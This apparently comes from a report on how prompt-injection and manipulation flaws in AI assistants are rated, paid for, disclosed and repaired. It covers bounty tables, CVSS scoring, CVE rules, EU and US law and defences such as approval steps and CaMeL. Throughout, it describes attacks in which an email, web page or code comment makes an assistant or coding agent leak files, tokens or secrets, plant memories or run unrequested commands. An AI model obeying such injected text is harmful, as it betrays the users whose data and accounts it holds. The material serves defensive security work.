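In practice, "nothing" seems to include ordinary use of the product. EchoLeak worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question, and Microsoft still rated it critical.

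A separate part of the table covers attackers who use a model to infer information they shouldn't have, where the rating depends on how sensitive the information is. Stealing highly confidential weights is Critical, and extracting another user's confidential prompts is Important. These ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident enough that the information is correct, which excludes secrets the model may have invented.

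The two parts of the table can give the same flaw different ratings. Suppose a stranger gets an assistant to reveal part of Maria's conversation without her doing anything. This is Important at most if rated as input extraction, but Critical if rated as a prompt injection that takes another user's data without a click. A reviewer should note which row they used.

In an older version of its severity table, Microsoft rated poisoning Critical if the model serves other people and Low if it serves only the attacker. The current version has no rows for poisoning, though Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws the table doesn't cover.

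The old poisoning rule was much stricter than the current injection rule. If poisoned training data made a shop's bot recommend one brand of boots to every customer, the flaw was Critical, but an injected web page that does the same to one customer's answer has no severity. Poisoning should rate higher because it reaches more people and lasts longer, but it is hard to see why the gap should span the whole scale.

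### What the table leaves out

The table depends mainly on whose data or account the attack reaches and whether the victim has to do anything. Both are good criteria because reviewers can usually establish them from a transcript and a log. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit but sets no thresholds for it.

The injection rows don't account for how often the attack works, how many people it could reach, how much data it steals or how long its effect lasts. An attack that leaks one calendar entry in 2% of attempts starts at the same severity level as one that empties a mailbox every time. Leaving out duration is a particular problem for planted memories. Saving a false note could be Critical if it counts as a privileged action on Maria's behalf, but it has no rating if it counts as influence over later answers.

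The table also lists nothing between Important and a content issue. The supplier's email that makes an invoice look approved belongs between the two, because it could cost Maria's company more than a leaked file would. Microsoft's Copilot bounty lists payments for Moderate inference manipulation, so staff must be able to lower a rating, but the table doesn't describe an injection that would be Moderate.

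### Grading by what the attacker gains

0DIN, which Mozilla runs, grades attacks on applications by three verbs from conventional security. As of April 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered these amounts:

| Grade | What the attacker makes the application do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Disclose files, emails, keys, memory or other users' data | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Write | Change or delete files, records, settings or content in other accounts | $2,500 to $7,500 |
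| Execute | Run commands, contact the attacker's servers or act on outside systems | $5,000 to $15,000 |

This handles planted memories better than Microsoft's table does, because a stranger who adds a note to someone's account has clearly written to it. But the grades overlap, because if stolen data leaves in a request to the attacker's server, the same theft is both a read and an execute.

In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* had a separate reward list for flaws in models themselves. 0DIN offered $5,000 for "content manipulation", which means putting harmful or misleading material into the data a model consumes or produces, and $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak. The supplier's invoice trick might therefore earn $5,000 from 0DIN and nothing from Microsoft. 0DIN also listed $100 for extracting a system prompt but marked that category as not applicable for every model it named.

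Google bases rewards on the kind of harm and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek reports that, under rules introduced in October 2025, a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. A flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in the lowest tier. Search, Gemini Apps and Google Workspace are flagship products, while TechRadar puts AI Studio and the coding agent Jules in a lower tier. Multipliers for the report can raise the top award from $20,000 to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

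The product tiers are presumably a proxy for the number of people at risk, which Microsoft's table leaves out. The proxy is crude, because someone whose files leak through a minor product is no better off than if they had leaked through Gmail.

*Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, lists a cap of $5,000 for context manipulation, the category that best fits a planted memory. If that is right, Google would pay at most a third as much for a report like Rehberger's first one on ChatGPT as for one like his second, which added data theft.

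### How CVSS produces a score

Most companies also use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to compare flaws across products. It rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical.

Version 3.1, which is still common, has one part for how easy the attack is and another for the damage. The assessor answers four questions about ease, and each answer has a fixed value. For an attack that arrives over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), no login (0.85) and no action by the victim (0.85), the first part is

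8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The damage depends on the loss of confidentiality C, integrity I and availability A. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one, and they combine as

D = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A).

If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is 6.42 × D plus the first part, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the damage spreads to something under separate control, which CVSS calls a change of scope, a slightly different formula gives a higher score.

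Now suppose a stranger emails Maria, and her assistant sends him her files without any click. She has suffered a high loss of confidentiality, so D = 0.56 and the score is 3.60 + 3.89, or 7.5 after rounding. But an assessor could reasonably make other choices:

| Assessor's view of the attack | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The damage stays within the assistant | 7.5 | High |
| The damage spreads to Maria's files, which are under separate control | 8.6 | High |
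| It spreads, and an email sent in her name is also a low loss of integrity | 9.3 | Critical |
| As for 9.3, but the victim has to click | 8.2 | High |
| As for 9.3, but success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | 7.5 | High |

EchoLeak also scored 9.3. The first three rows describe the same attack, so a reviewer should record the answers as well as the score. Tripwire, a security company, compared CVSS with Microsoft's general severity labels by scoring Microsoft's descriptions instead of matching the labels. Maria's case shows why that is sensible, because it would be Critical under Microsoft's AI table whichever of the first three scores an assessor preferred.

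### Where CVSS fits manipulation badly

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. The closest metric in version 3.1 is Attack Complexity, which covers whether the attack needs conditions outside the attacker's control and can only be low or high. An injection that works 2% of the time might score 7.5 and one that works 90% of the time 9.3, but one that works 40% of the time has to be rated the same as one or the other.

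The score also depends on what the assistant can access, which may differ between customers. The same malicious email sent to the same model could leak a whole mailbox at one company and only a lunch menu at another. CVSS reduces this problem by letting customers adjust a score for their own systems, but the published score is still based on an assumption about a typical deployment.

CVSS fits misuse even less well. A jailbreak that gets a user weapons advice harms none of the three properties, so D is 0 and the CVSS score is 0. That score is correct for what CVSS measures, but it is useless for deciding whether to fix the safeguard.

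CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, removes one source of disagreement by rating harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. It also adds a "passive" level of interaction for victims who are using a product normally. An employee who asks Copilot a question would probably fit there. The system still has no measure of how often an attack succeeds and no category for misuse.

### OWASP's proposal

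OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) describes the first draft, which added autonomy, tool use and unpredictable behaviour to conventional scoring.

In version 0.8, OWASP starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it using ten amplification factors, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations. OWASP reasons that an agent's abilities make an ordinary weakness more dangerous. An injection should score higher if Maria's assistant can send email without asking her than if it can only save drafts.

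This makes deployments easier to compare, but it risks counting the same thing twice. An assessor may already have rated the attack's loss of confidentiality as high because the assistant can send email. OWASP also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring the distance between them. A fully autonomous agent ranks above a partly autonomous one, but nobody has measured by how much, so a score built from ten such ratings will look more precise than the judgements behind it.

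OWASP lists ten core risks from most to least severe, as judged by experts. Tool misuse comes first, memory and context manipulation sixth, and goal and instruction manipulation last. Maria's email manipulates the assistant's instructions to misuse a tool, so it could rank first or last. OWASP acknowledges that the risks overlap.

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. OWASP had expected to release version 1.0 during 2026. Until the method is final, anyone who quotes an AIVSS score should also give the version number and the CVSS score it is based on.

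### One email under each program

The table below rates the email to Maria as if each company had made her assistant. It assumes a well-written report and an attack that works in at least half of attempts, as OpenAI requires.

| Program and date of terms | Level or category | Highest listed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot, May 2026 | Critical | $8,000 as inference manipulation |
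| Microsoft 365 Copilot event, February to March 2026 | Critical | $8,000 |
| Google, October 2025 | Data exfiltration, flagship product | $15,000 before multipliers |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Third-party prompt injection | $7,500 |
| 0DIN, April 2026 | Read, or possibly execute | $5,000, or $15,000 as execute |

Small details could change several of these. Microsoft's consumer program pays up to $12,000 for critical information disclosure, and a report that qualifies for several awards gets the highest one. It isn't clear whether a theft by injection qualifies for both. At Google, the reporter might argue that sending an email in Maria's name changes her account, which could raise the base award to $20,000. But one of Google's examples of a qualifying bug, sending a summary of someone's email to the attacker, looks more like data exfiltration.

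0DIN's grade depends mostly on the means of delivery. Files and emails are under "read", while a request to the attacker's server is under "execute". An attack that loads an image from that server, as EchoLeak did, therefore fits the higher "execute" grade more clearly than one that sends an ordinary email. The product also matters, since 0DIN's list includes Microsoft's Copilot but marks prompt injection as not applicable for Gemini in Google Workspace.

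Anthropic isn't in the table because its public bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so there is no published level to apply.

### Microsoft's two reward tables

The prices that Microsoft offered at its Microsoft 365 Copilot event were close to those of the continuing consumer program:

| Critical flaw, high-quality report | Microsoft 365 Copilot event | Consumer Copilot, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
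| Code injection | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Information disclosure | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Model manipulation | No row | No row |

The consumer program also pays up to $1,000 for inference manipulation rated Moderate, which the event did not reward. Microsoft can choose to pay more than the listed amount in both.

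Neither table has a row for model manipulation in Microsoft's narrow sense. Microsoft removed the consumer program's row to match the severity table, but we can't tell why the severity table changed. Microsoft may have come to see poisoning as less important, too hard for outsiders to demonstrate, or better handled under another category.

The quality of a report can affect the reward more than the severity of the flaw. For inference manipulation, a high-quality report of an Important flaw, such as a one-click attack, earns $4,000, while a low-quality report of a Critical flaw, such as a zero-click attack, earns $2,000.

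### Do OpenAI's higher rewards reach manipulation?

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than fourfold on average. According to Pogorelec, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can still earn up to $100,000. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported the earlier increase to that cap from $20,000. Bonuses for report quality and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

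These increases apply to the Security Bug Bounty. Reports of hijacked agents go to the Safety Bug Bounty, and Pogorelec doesn't mention any change to its $7,500 maximum. Most manipulation reports therefore probably don't benefit from the increases. To earn the $7,500, a report must include clear recommended steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek.

OpenAI can move reports between the programs. If an injection succeeds because of a conventional flaw, such as an access check that the software skips, that flaw could belong in the security program. In the ChatGPT macOS app leak, for example, the planted memory was model behaviour, but the app's failure to block the attacker's images was an ordinary software mistake. A reporter with a similar case should describe the software mistake separately and show that it would matter even if OpenAI trained the model to ignore the particular instruction.

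OpenAI also applied the new ranges to security reports still waiting for a decision, and it promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

### What the prices signal

The largest bounties are for control of infrastructure. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) describes an award for architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control in Google's cloud. The $250,000 award is more than sixteen times Google's base award for stealing data through a flagship AI product.

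Part of the difference must reflect how much damage each flaw can do. An administrator in a cloud system may reach many customers at once, whereas an injection usually works through one victim's assistant and inherits that person's permissions. But damage can't explain all of the difference, since Microsoft gives the same Critical rating to flaws whose maximum payments differ by $22,000.

A bounty also has to attract people with the right skills, so flaws that take longer to find need higher rewards. Suppose a tester needs 20 hours to find a prompt injection worth $8,000 and 200 hours to find a code injection worth $30,000. The prompt injection pays $400 an hour and the code injection pays $150. A company could offer less for prompt injections than for code injections and still receive more prompt injection reports.

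The companies' explanations mostly describe what they want outsiders to look for. OpenAI says it wants to encourage independent researchers, and pays extra for a reliable demonstration because it helps engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reports that Google quadrupled base rewards for memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program handles its memory, as part of a new focus on complex ones. Microsoft says it wants reports of significant technical vulnerabilities that directly and demonstrably affect customers' security. None of this explains why a successful prompt injection should earn a smaller reward than a code injection of the same severity.

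One likely reason is that a company gets less for its money from a report of a prompt injection. Such a report may lead only to training that makes one kind of attack less likely to work, while a report of a code injection often leads to a fix that removes the flaw.

A low reward is therefore poor evidence that a flaw is minor. The team deciding how soon to protect Maria's files should use the severity rating, the success rate and the number of users exposed, not the reward table, which is for deciding what to pay the reporter.

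## Reporting the flaw and making it public

A severity rating helps only if the report reaches someone who can fix the flaw. For an AI product, that may be more than one company, and the company that receives the report will usually want a say in when the flaw becomes public.

### Choosing who to tell

It is best to report a flaw first to whoever controls the part that failed. Suppose a stranger's email makes Maria's assistant send away her files. The assistant's maker decides what it can read and whether it needs her approval to send anything, so that company can add an approval step without waiting for anyone to retrain a model. The model's developer should also hear about the attack if it works in products that share little besides the model, or if it defeats a safeguard that the developer runs.

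Longpre and colleagues use Claude as an example of a model that reaches users by several routes, including Anthropic's website, its developer interface and other firms' products, such as the programming tool Cursor. A comment in a source file might get Claude to run a command that the programmer never asked for. Cursor users could then be exposed even if Cursor's own code contained no mistake. Anthropic might train its next model to resist the comment, but Cursor users would still be exposed until Cursor switched to that model. Cursor could protect them sooner by requiring approval for the command. The comment would have no effect in a rival tool that used the same model but already required approval.

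A reporter who can use both products should try the attack in each. If it works only in Cursor, the report should go to Cursor. If it also works in Anthropic's own products, the report should go to both companies. Developers told Longpre's team that to fix a problem they need to know the model, version, access route and location, which matters because of local laws. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

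A coordinator such as CERT/CC is most useful when a vendor doesn't answer or when a flaw affects many companies, as with the jailbreaks it publicised in 2025. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so a report to one company may not reach the others.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre's team compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases to find out what reporters face. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The table shows seven of the systems, along with FLARE-AI, the form the team built in response.

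| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8 or 9 | 10 to 12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 | Yes |

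Only three of the 12 existing systems accept anonymous reports, and all three are in the table. Anonymity matters to an employee who finds a flaw in a product her employer sells.

A long form gives the triage team more information, but fewer people will finish it. It can also still leave out important questions. Recipients said they need to know whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

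FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI stops the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal, even as evidence. Reporters who complete the report can download it or choose developers, security agencies and databases to send it to. The software suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and by default it stores nothing.

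FLARE-AI is an early demo. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it, and security researchers have tried prototypes by filing flaws they had already found. But Longpre and colleagues give no figures for real use, and they leave its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. For now it is a good way to prepare a report, but anyone who wants a bounty should still file through the company's own program. Anyone who sends a report through the demo should check that each recipient got it.

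### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE entry

Security teams use CVE identifiers to track flaws in the products they run, and their scanning tools search for them. More than 500 organisations around the world, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign these identifiers. Many are companies that handle flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, must get the first chance to assign an identifier.

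Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July, so it now makes the first decision on flaws in Claude products.

A CNA should assign an entry if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is public or soon will be. The case is stronger if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company have to act on it or assess their own risk. The maker doesn't need to have a fix ready.

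The maker's refusal to assign an entry isn't final. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it has to get another organisation to assign the entry. If the flaw isn't public yet and the CNA denies it's a vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute. MITRE, which runs a CNA of last resort, can then assign an entry over the maker's objection. MITRE says this is common when a CNA only issues entries above some threshold of risk.

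Disagreement about a reported flaw can remain visible after the flaw is made public. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* marks an entry for Claude Code as "Disputed". The entry concerns ordinary command injection, not manipulation of the model, but a contested prompt injection could carry the same label.

Several of the general rules bear on manipulation:

- **Getting past a filter.** Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method shouldn't count by itself, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its code contains a specific flaw. Slipping an email past an injection classifier therefore probably wouldn't earn an entry, but using that email to steal files could.
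- **Backdoors.** A CNA may treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability. A poisoned model could qualify.
- **Shared models.** If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product, and a secure way to use that product exists, each vulnerable product gets its own entry. If no secure way exists, a single entry covers them all.

The rule on shared products turns NVIDIA's argument about where to place the blame into a practical test of whether the model can be used securely. It can, because a model that obeys text in an email is still fairly safe in an assistant that can't send or change anything. On that reading, Cursor and its rival would each need a separate entry if both ran the command without approval. The rules also favour separate entries when the CNA isn't sure.

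An entry must also give the flaw's type or cause, although a CNA can add this later if it doesn't yet know it. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of such types, has one for prompt injection, but warns that an indirect injection or a jailbreak may have a different root cause. For example, a developer may have mistakenly trusted a third party's text. In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed a draft playbook meant to clarify when flaws like prompt injection should get entries.

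### Flaws that disappear without an update

A CVE entry usually identifies the version customers should replace. If Anthropic retrains a model on its own servers or adds a classifier, everyone who uses the model through Anthropic's website gets the change at once without installing anything. A company could therefore conclude that an entry would serve no purpose.

The CVE rules cover hosted services. They provide a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services, and they let an entry identify the affected product by date if it has no useful version number. EchoLeak got an entry even though Microsoft had fixed it centrally.

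Customers may also have work to do after a central fix. The fix doesn't recover stolen files or replace a leaked password, and it may not remove a false note from the memory of Maria's assistant. Without a public notice, her employer wouldn't know to search its logs from March to May, when the flaw was open.

An entry has to list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and these labels are hard to apply to a model. A provider can change a model several times under one name, and an attack that worked in 40% of tries may now work in 2%. Neither "affected" nor "unaffected" describes that change accurately. It is easier to write an accurate entry about a missing control around the model, such as an approval step, because the control was either in place on a given date or not.

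### Three paid reports and no public advisory

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two Johns Hopkins University researchers studied coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a software project. They read text that outsiders could write, such as comments and the titles of proposed changes. Their environment also held keys and tokens, which programs use like passwords. Guan showed that an outsider's text could make each agent reveal these secrets through GitHub.

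According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, two of the attacks needed no action by the victim. The attack on GitHub's Copilot required someone on the project to first assign the attacker's request to the agent. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them.

| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one tool and expanded its security documentation |
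| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the companies responded. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 when Guan confirmed that it could. Anthropic paid in November. GitHub at first dismissed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid in March. None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE entry, according to The Next Web. Guan's main worry was that people running older versions might never learn they were exposed, because scanners had no identifier to look for.

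Anthropic's bounty policy may explain why a flaw with a score of 9.4 earned only $100. The May 2026 version sets a $100 payment for reports that lead the company to document a security risk, and it treats most flaws in GitHub Actions as outside its core products. If similar terms applied in November, the amount was based on the type of fix and the product, not on a belief that the flaw was minor.

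GitHub's reply has some merit, since Guan himself called the deeper problem architectural. The agents had powerful tools and secrets in the same place as strangers' text. He told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left the agent's tools unchanged, and that Anthropic had removed one tool instead of allowing only the tools a security review needs. He hadn't tried a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. But customers need a warning about an architectural weakness at least as much as one about an ordinary bug, since they may be exposed to it for longer.

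There are good reasons to publish an entry under the current CVE rules, which recommend doing so here but don't require it. Anthropic expanded its documentation only after Guan's report, so customers who set up the agent earlier had less warning. Customers who had pinned the agent to an old version also had something to update. The best argument against an entry is that customers chose to run an agent on outsiders' text, and the rules don't normally count a risky setting as a vulnerability if an authorised user changed it and the risk was well documented. That argument is less persuasive because the fuller documentation came after the report.

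Prompt injections in coding tools can get CVE entries. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison) lists one in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, that let an attacker run code. Outsiders have also published warnings. Microsoft described how Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content, and in August *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A security team that relies on CVE entries alone could miss warnings like these.

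Other public records are a poor substitute so far. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the website of AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, and all the vulnerabilities dated from 2022 or 2023. The AI Incident Database is much more active, with 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but it concentrates on harm or near-harm, so a flaw that a researcher finds before it causes harm fits less well.

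### When a reporter may publish

In December 2024, Google summed up its position on AI flaws as "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks for reasonable notice before publication, and pays a bounty only if the reporter has given it time to fix the flaw. It doesn't try to control which flaws people publish or how, and it comments on drafts that reporters choose to share.

Anthropic's public program asks reporters to coordinate the timing of publication, and they may not reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or a third party until Anthropic confirms in writing. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, though it also refers reporters to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Google's terms let a reporter give notice and name a reasonable publication date, while a reporter in Anthropic's program may have to keep asking for confirmation.

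Anthropic's terms could cause trouble when a flaw affects several companies' products. Anthropic promises never to restrict reports about similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, so the reporter can tell Cursor what she found in Cursor. But if she uses FLARE-AI to send all recipients a single report that also describes the flaw in Claude Code, she may break those terms. It is safer to write a separate report for each company, covering only that company's product, and to ask Anthropic early for permission to involve a coordinator.

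The private jailbreak program's non-disclosure agreement is much more restrictive. It covers the jailbreaks, the test questions, the classifiers and the models tested, while Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever participants submit. It isn't clear why a participant should need permission to describe a jailbreak in general terms once it no longer works.

Since August, the CVE rules have limited the effect of such secrecy terms. A CNA must offer a way to request an entry without conditions that would prevent its publication, or it loses its right to decide first whether to assign one. This now applies to Anthropic, so someone who finds a vulnerability in Claude Code shouldn't have to accept a bounty program's secrecy terms to request an entry. Jailbreaks generally don't qualify for an entry, so the rule won't help with most of them.

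### What safe harbor covers

Getting into a computer system without permission can be a crime even if the person only wanted to test its security. A company can reduce that risk by offering safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. Anthropic alone decides whether research on its systems qualifies for its safe harbor.

To stay within the policy, a tester must attack only her own accounts, do no more than she needs to prove the flaw, and keep none of the data she reaches. If she sees someone else's data by accident, she has to say so in the report. She also can't demand payment or threaten to publish irresponsibly. A tester who wants to discuss both a reward and a publication date would be wise to use separate messages, so that neither looks like a condition of the other.

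A safe harbor promise binds only the company that made it. Anthropic can't promise that Cursor won't sue or that a prosecutor won't investigate. This matters more for manipulation than for many other flaws, because a tester has to put an indirect injection somewhere, often in a place that belongs to a third party. Someone repeating Guan's tests should create her own software project and fill it with fake keys. If she plants a comment in a stranger's project and real keys leak, Anthropic's safe harbor is unlikely to help her.

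### What companies must report by law

Company policies set out what reporters may do. The laws covered here impose duties on companies, and none of the five provisions in the table requires an outside researcher to report a flaw.

| Provision | What it covers | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Flaws, through a duty to build resistant systems | None | Original start date August 2026, with a delay proposed |
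| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for the gravest | Depends on when the high-risk rules apply |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
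| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing model manipulation. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, and it names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. It would probably cover the recruiter's CV tool, but it wouldn't cover most email assistants. The article doesn't require anyone to report a flaw.

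Article 73 does require a report, but only after a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a hidden instruction in a CV led the tool to discriminate unlawfully against other applicants, the provider might have to report it. A researcher's demonstration on invented CVs wouldn't count as a serious incident. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check the date that now applies to its system. A provider can't use FLARE-AI to meet its duty under Article 73, because FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators.

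The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that requires reports about vulnerabilities themselves, and only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited one. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users, a step Guan found missing. His tests wouldn't have triggered the reporting duty even if it had applied then, because he was acting in good faith. If a thief used the same attack today, the manufacturer might have to report it. The Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU and the remote services they depend on, so it applies more clearly to an installed coding agent than to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

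The two American laws apply to developers of the most advanced models and mainly address catastrophic harm. SB 53, for example, covers tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury. The theft of Maria's mailbox would fall far below that threshold, and so would a jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone. These two laws may therefore not require a company that receives a report of either to tell a regulator, and whether the public learns of it will depend on the company and the person who found the flaw.

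## Judging whether the flaw has been fixed

A company that says it has fixed a manipulation flaw may mean several things. Suppose a stranger's email made Maria's AI assistant send her files to him. The company could require Maria's approval before the assistant sends anything, train the model to ignore such emails, or redesign the assistant so that nothing in an email can decide which tools it uses. The reviewer needs to know which repair the company made, because each can fail differently.

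### Closing the path to harm

The quickest repair is often to block the action that caused the harm. If the software refuses to load images from unknown servers, an attacker can't use one to send data out, whatever they get the model to write. But this protects against only one consequence. After OpenAI closed the image leak in ChatGPT's macOS app in 2024, a website could still plant false memories.

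A broader version takes away the assistant's tools when it first reads a stranger's text. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for assistants that set their plan before reading anything untrusted, this stops injected instructions from leaking data. The software has to withdraw every tool an injection could use for the rest of the task. The proof also assumes that each injected instruction triggers only one tool call, and that secret information doesn't determine when the model follows injected instructions. It doesn't cover other damage, such as deleted files.

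If the assistant reads the email and looks up Maria's account number before it loses the ability to send messages, it can still send one after the lookup.

Approval steps can fail in a similar way. Suppose Maria approves a reply, but the software records only that the assistant may send one message. If the model follows instructions in the stranger's email, it can use her approval to send a message containing her private data instead. The software should therefore let the assistant send only the exact message she approved.

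These controls also interfere with legitimate work. A strict list of permitted actions in *aiAuthZ* (2026) blocked the attacker's tool calls but cut success on ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80%, because it also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. People also stop reading approval requests when they are too frequent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that software could ask less often if it tracked which data came from untrusted sources. With one model, this reduced requests from about 48 to 19 over a set of tasks, with a similar completion rate.

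### Lowering the success rate

Training, filters and warnings in the system prompt make an attack less likely to work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan test in which attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, argue that no defence relying only on the model's judgement can guarantee safety. Two documents can have identical text even though one is by a colleague who may authorise a payment and the other is by a stranger who may not. A defence that sees only the text and the user's request has to treat both the same way, so it will either allow the stranger's payment or refuse the colleague's. To tell them apart, the software needs a reliable record of who wrote each document.

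Written instructions to the model are a particularly weak repair. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested repairs to skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a specific job. Thirteen of 30 runs went wrong before the repairs, and three still did afterwards. One repair correctly told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement, but the model ran the script anyway. Another put its warning in a troubleshooting section, which two models skipped before taking the harmful step.

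A company that reports a lower success rate should also say how many attempts the attacker had. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks on coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text from choosing actions

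Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known attempt to redesign an assistant around this problem. It splits the work between two language models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send her latest invoice to the accountant whose address is in Priya's email.

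1. The planning model turns her request into a short program: find Priya's email, extract the accountant's address, find the latest invoice and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If someone has hidden an order in the email to send Maria's bank statements, this model may be fooled, but it can only return a wrong address.
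4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Here the address came from an email and the invoice from Maria's private files.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. For example, the policy might allow invoices to go only to Maria's contacts. For any other address, the interpreter can block the message or ask her.

An attacker can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the assistant opened the email. They may still be able to change a value the program uses, so the interpreter needs the records and the policy.

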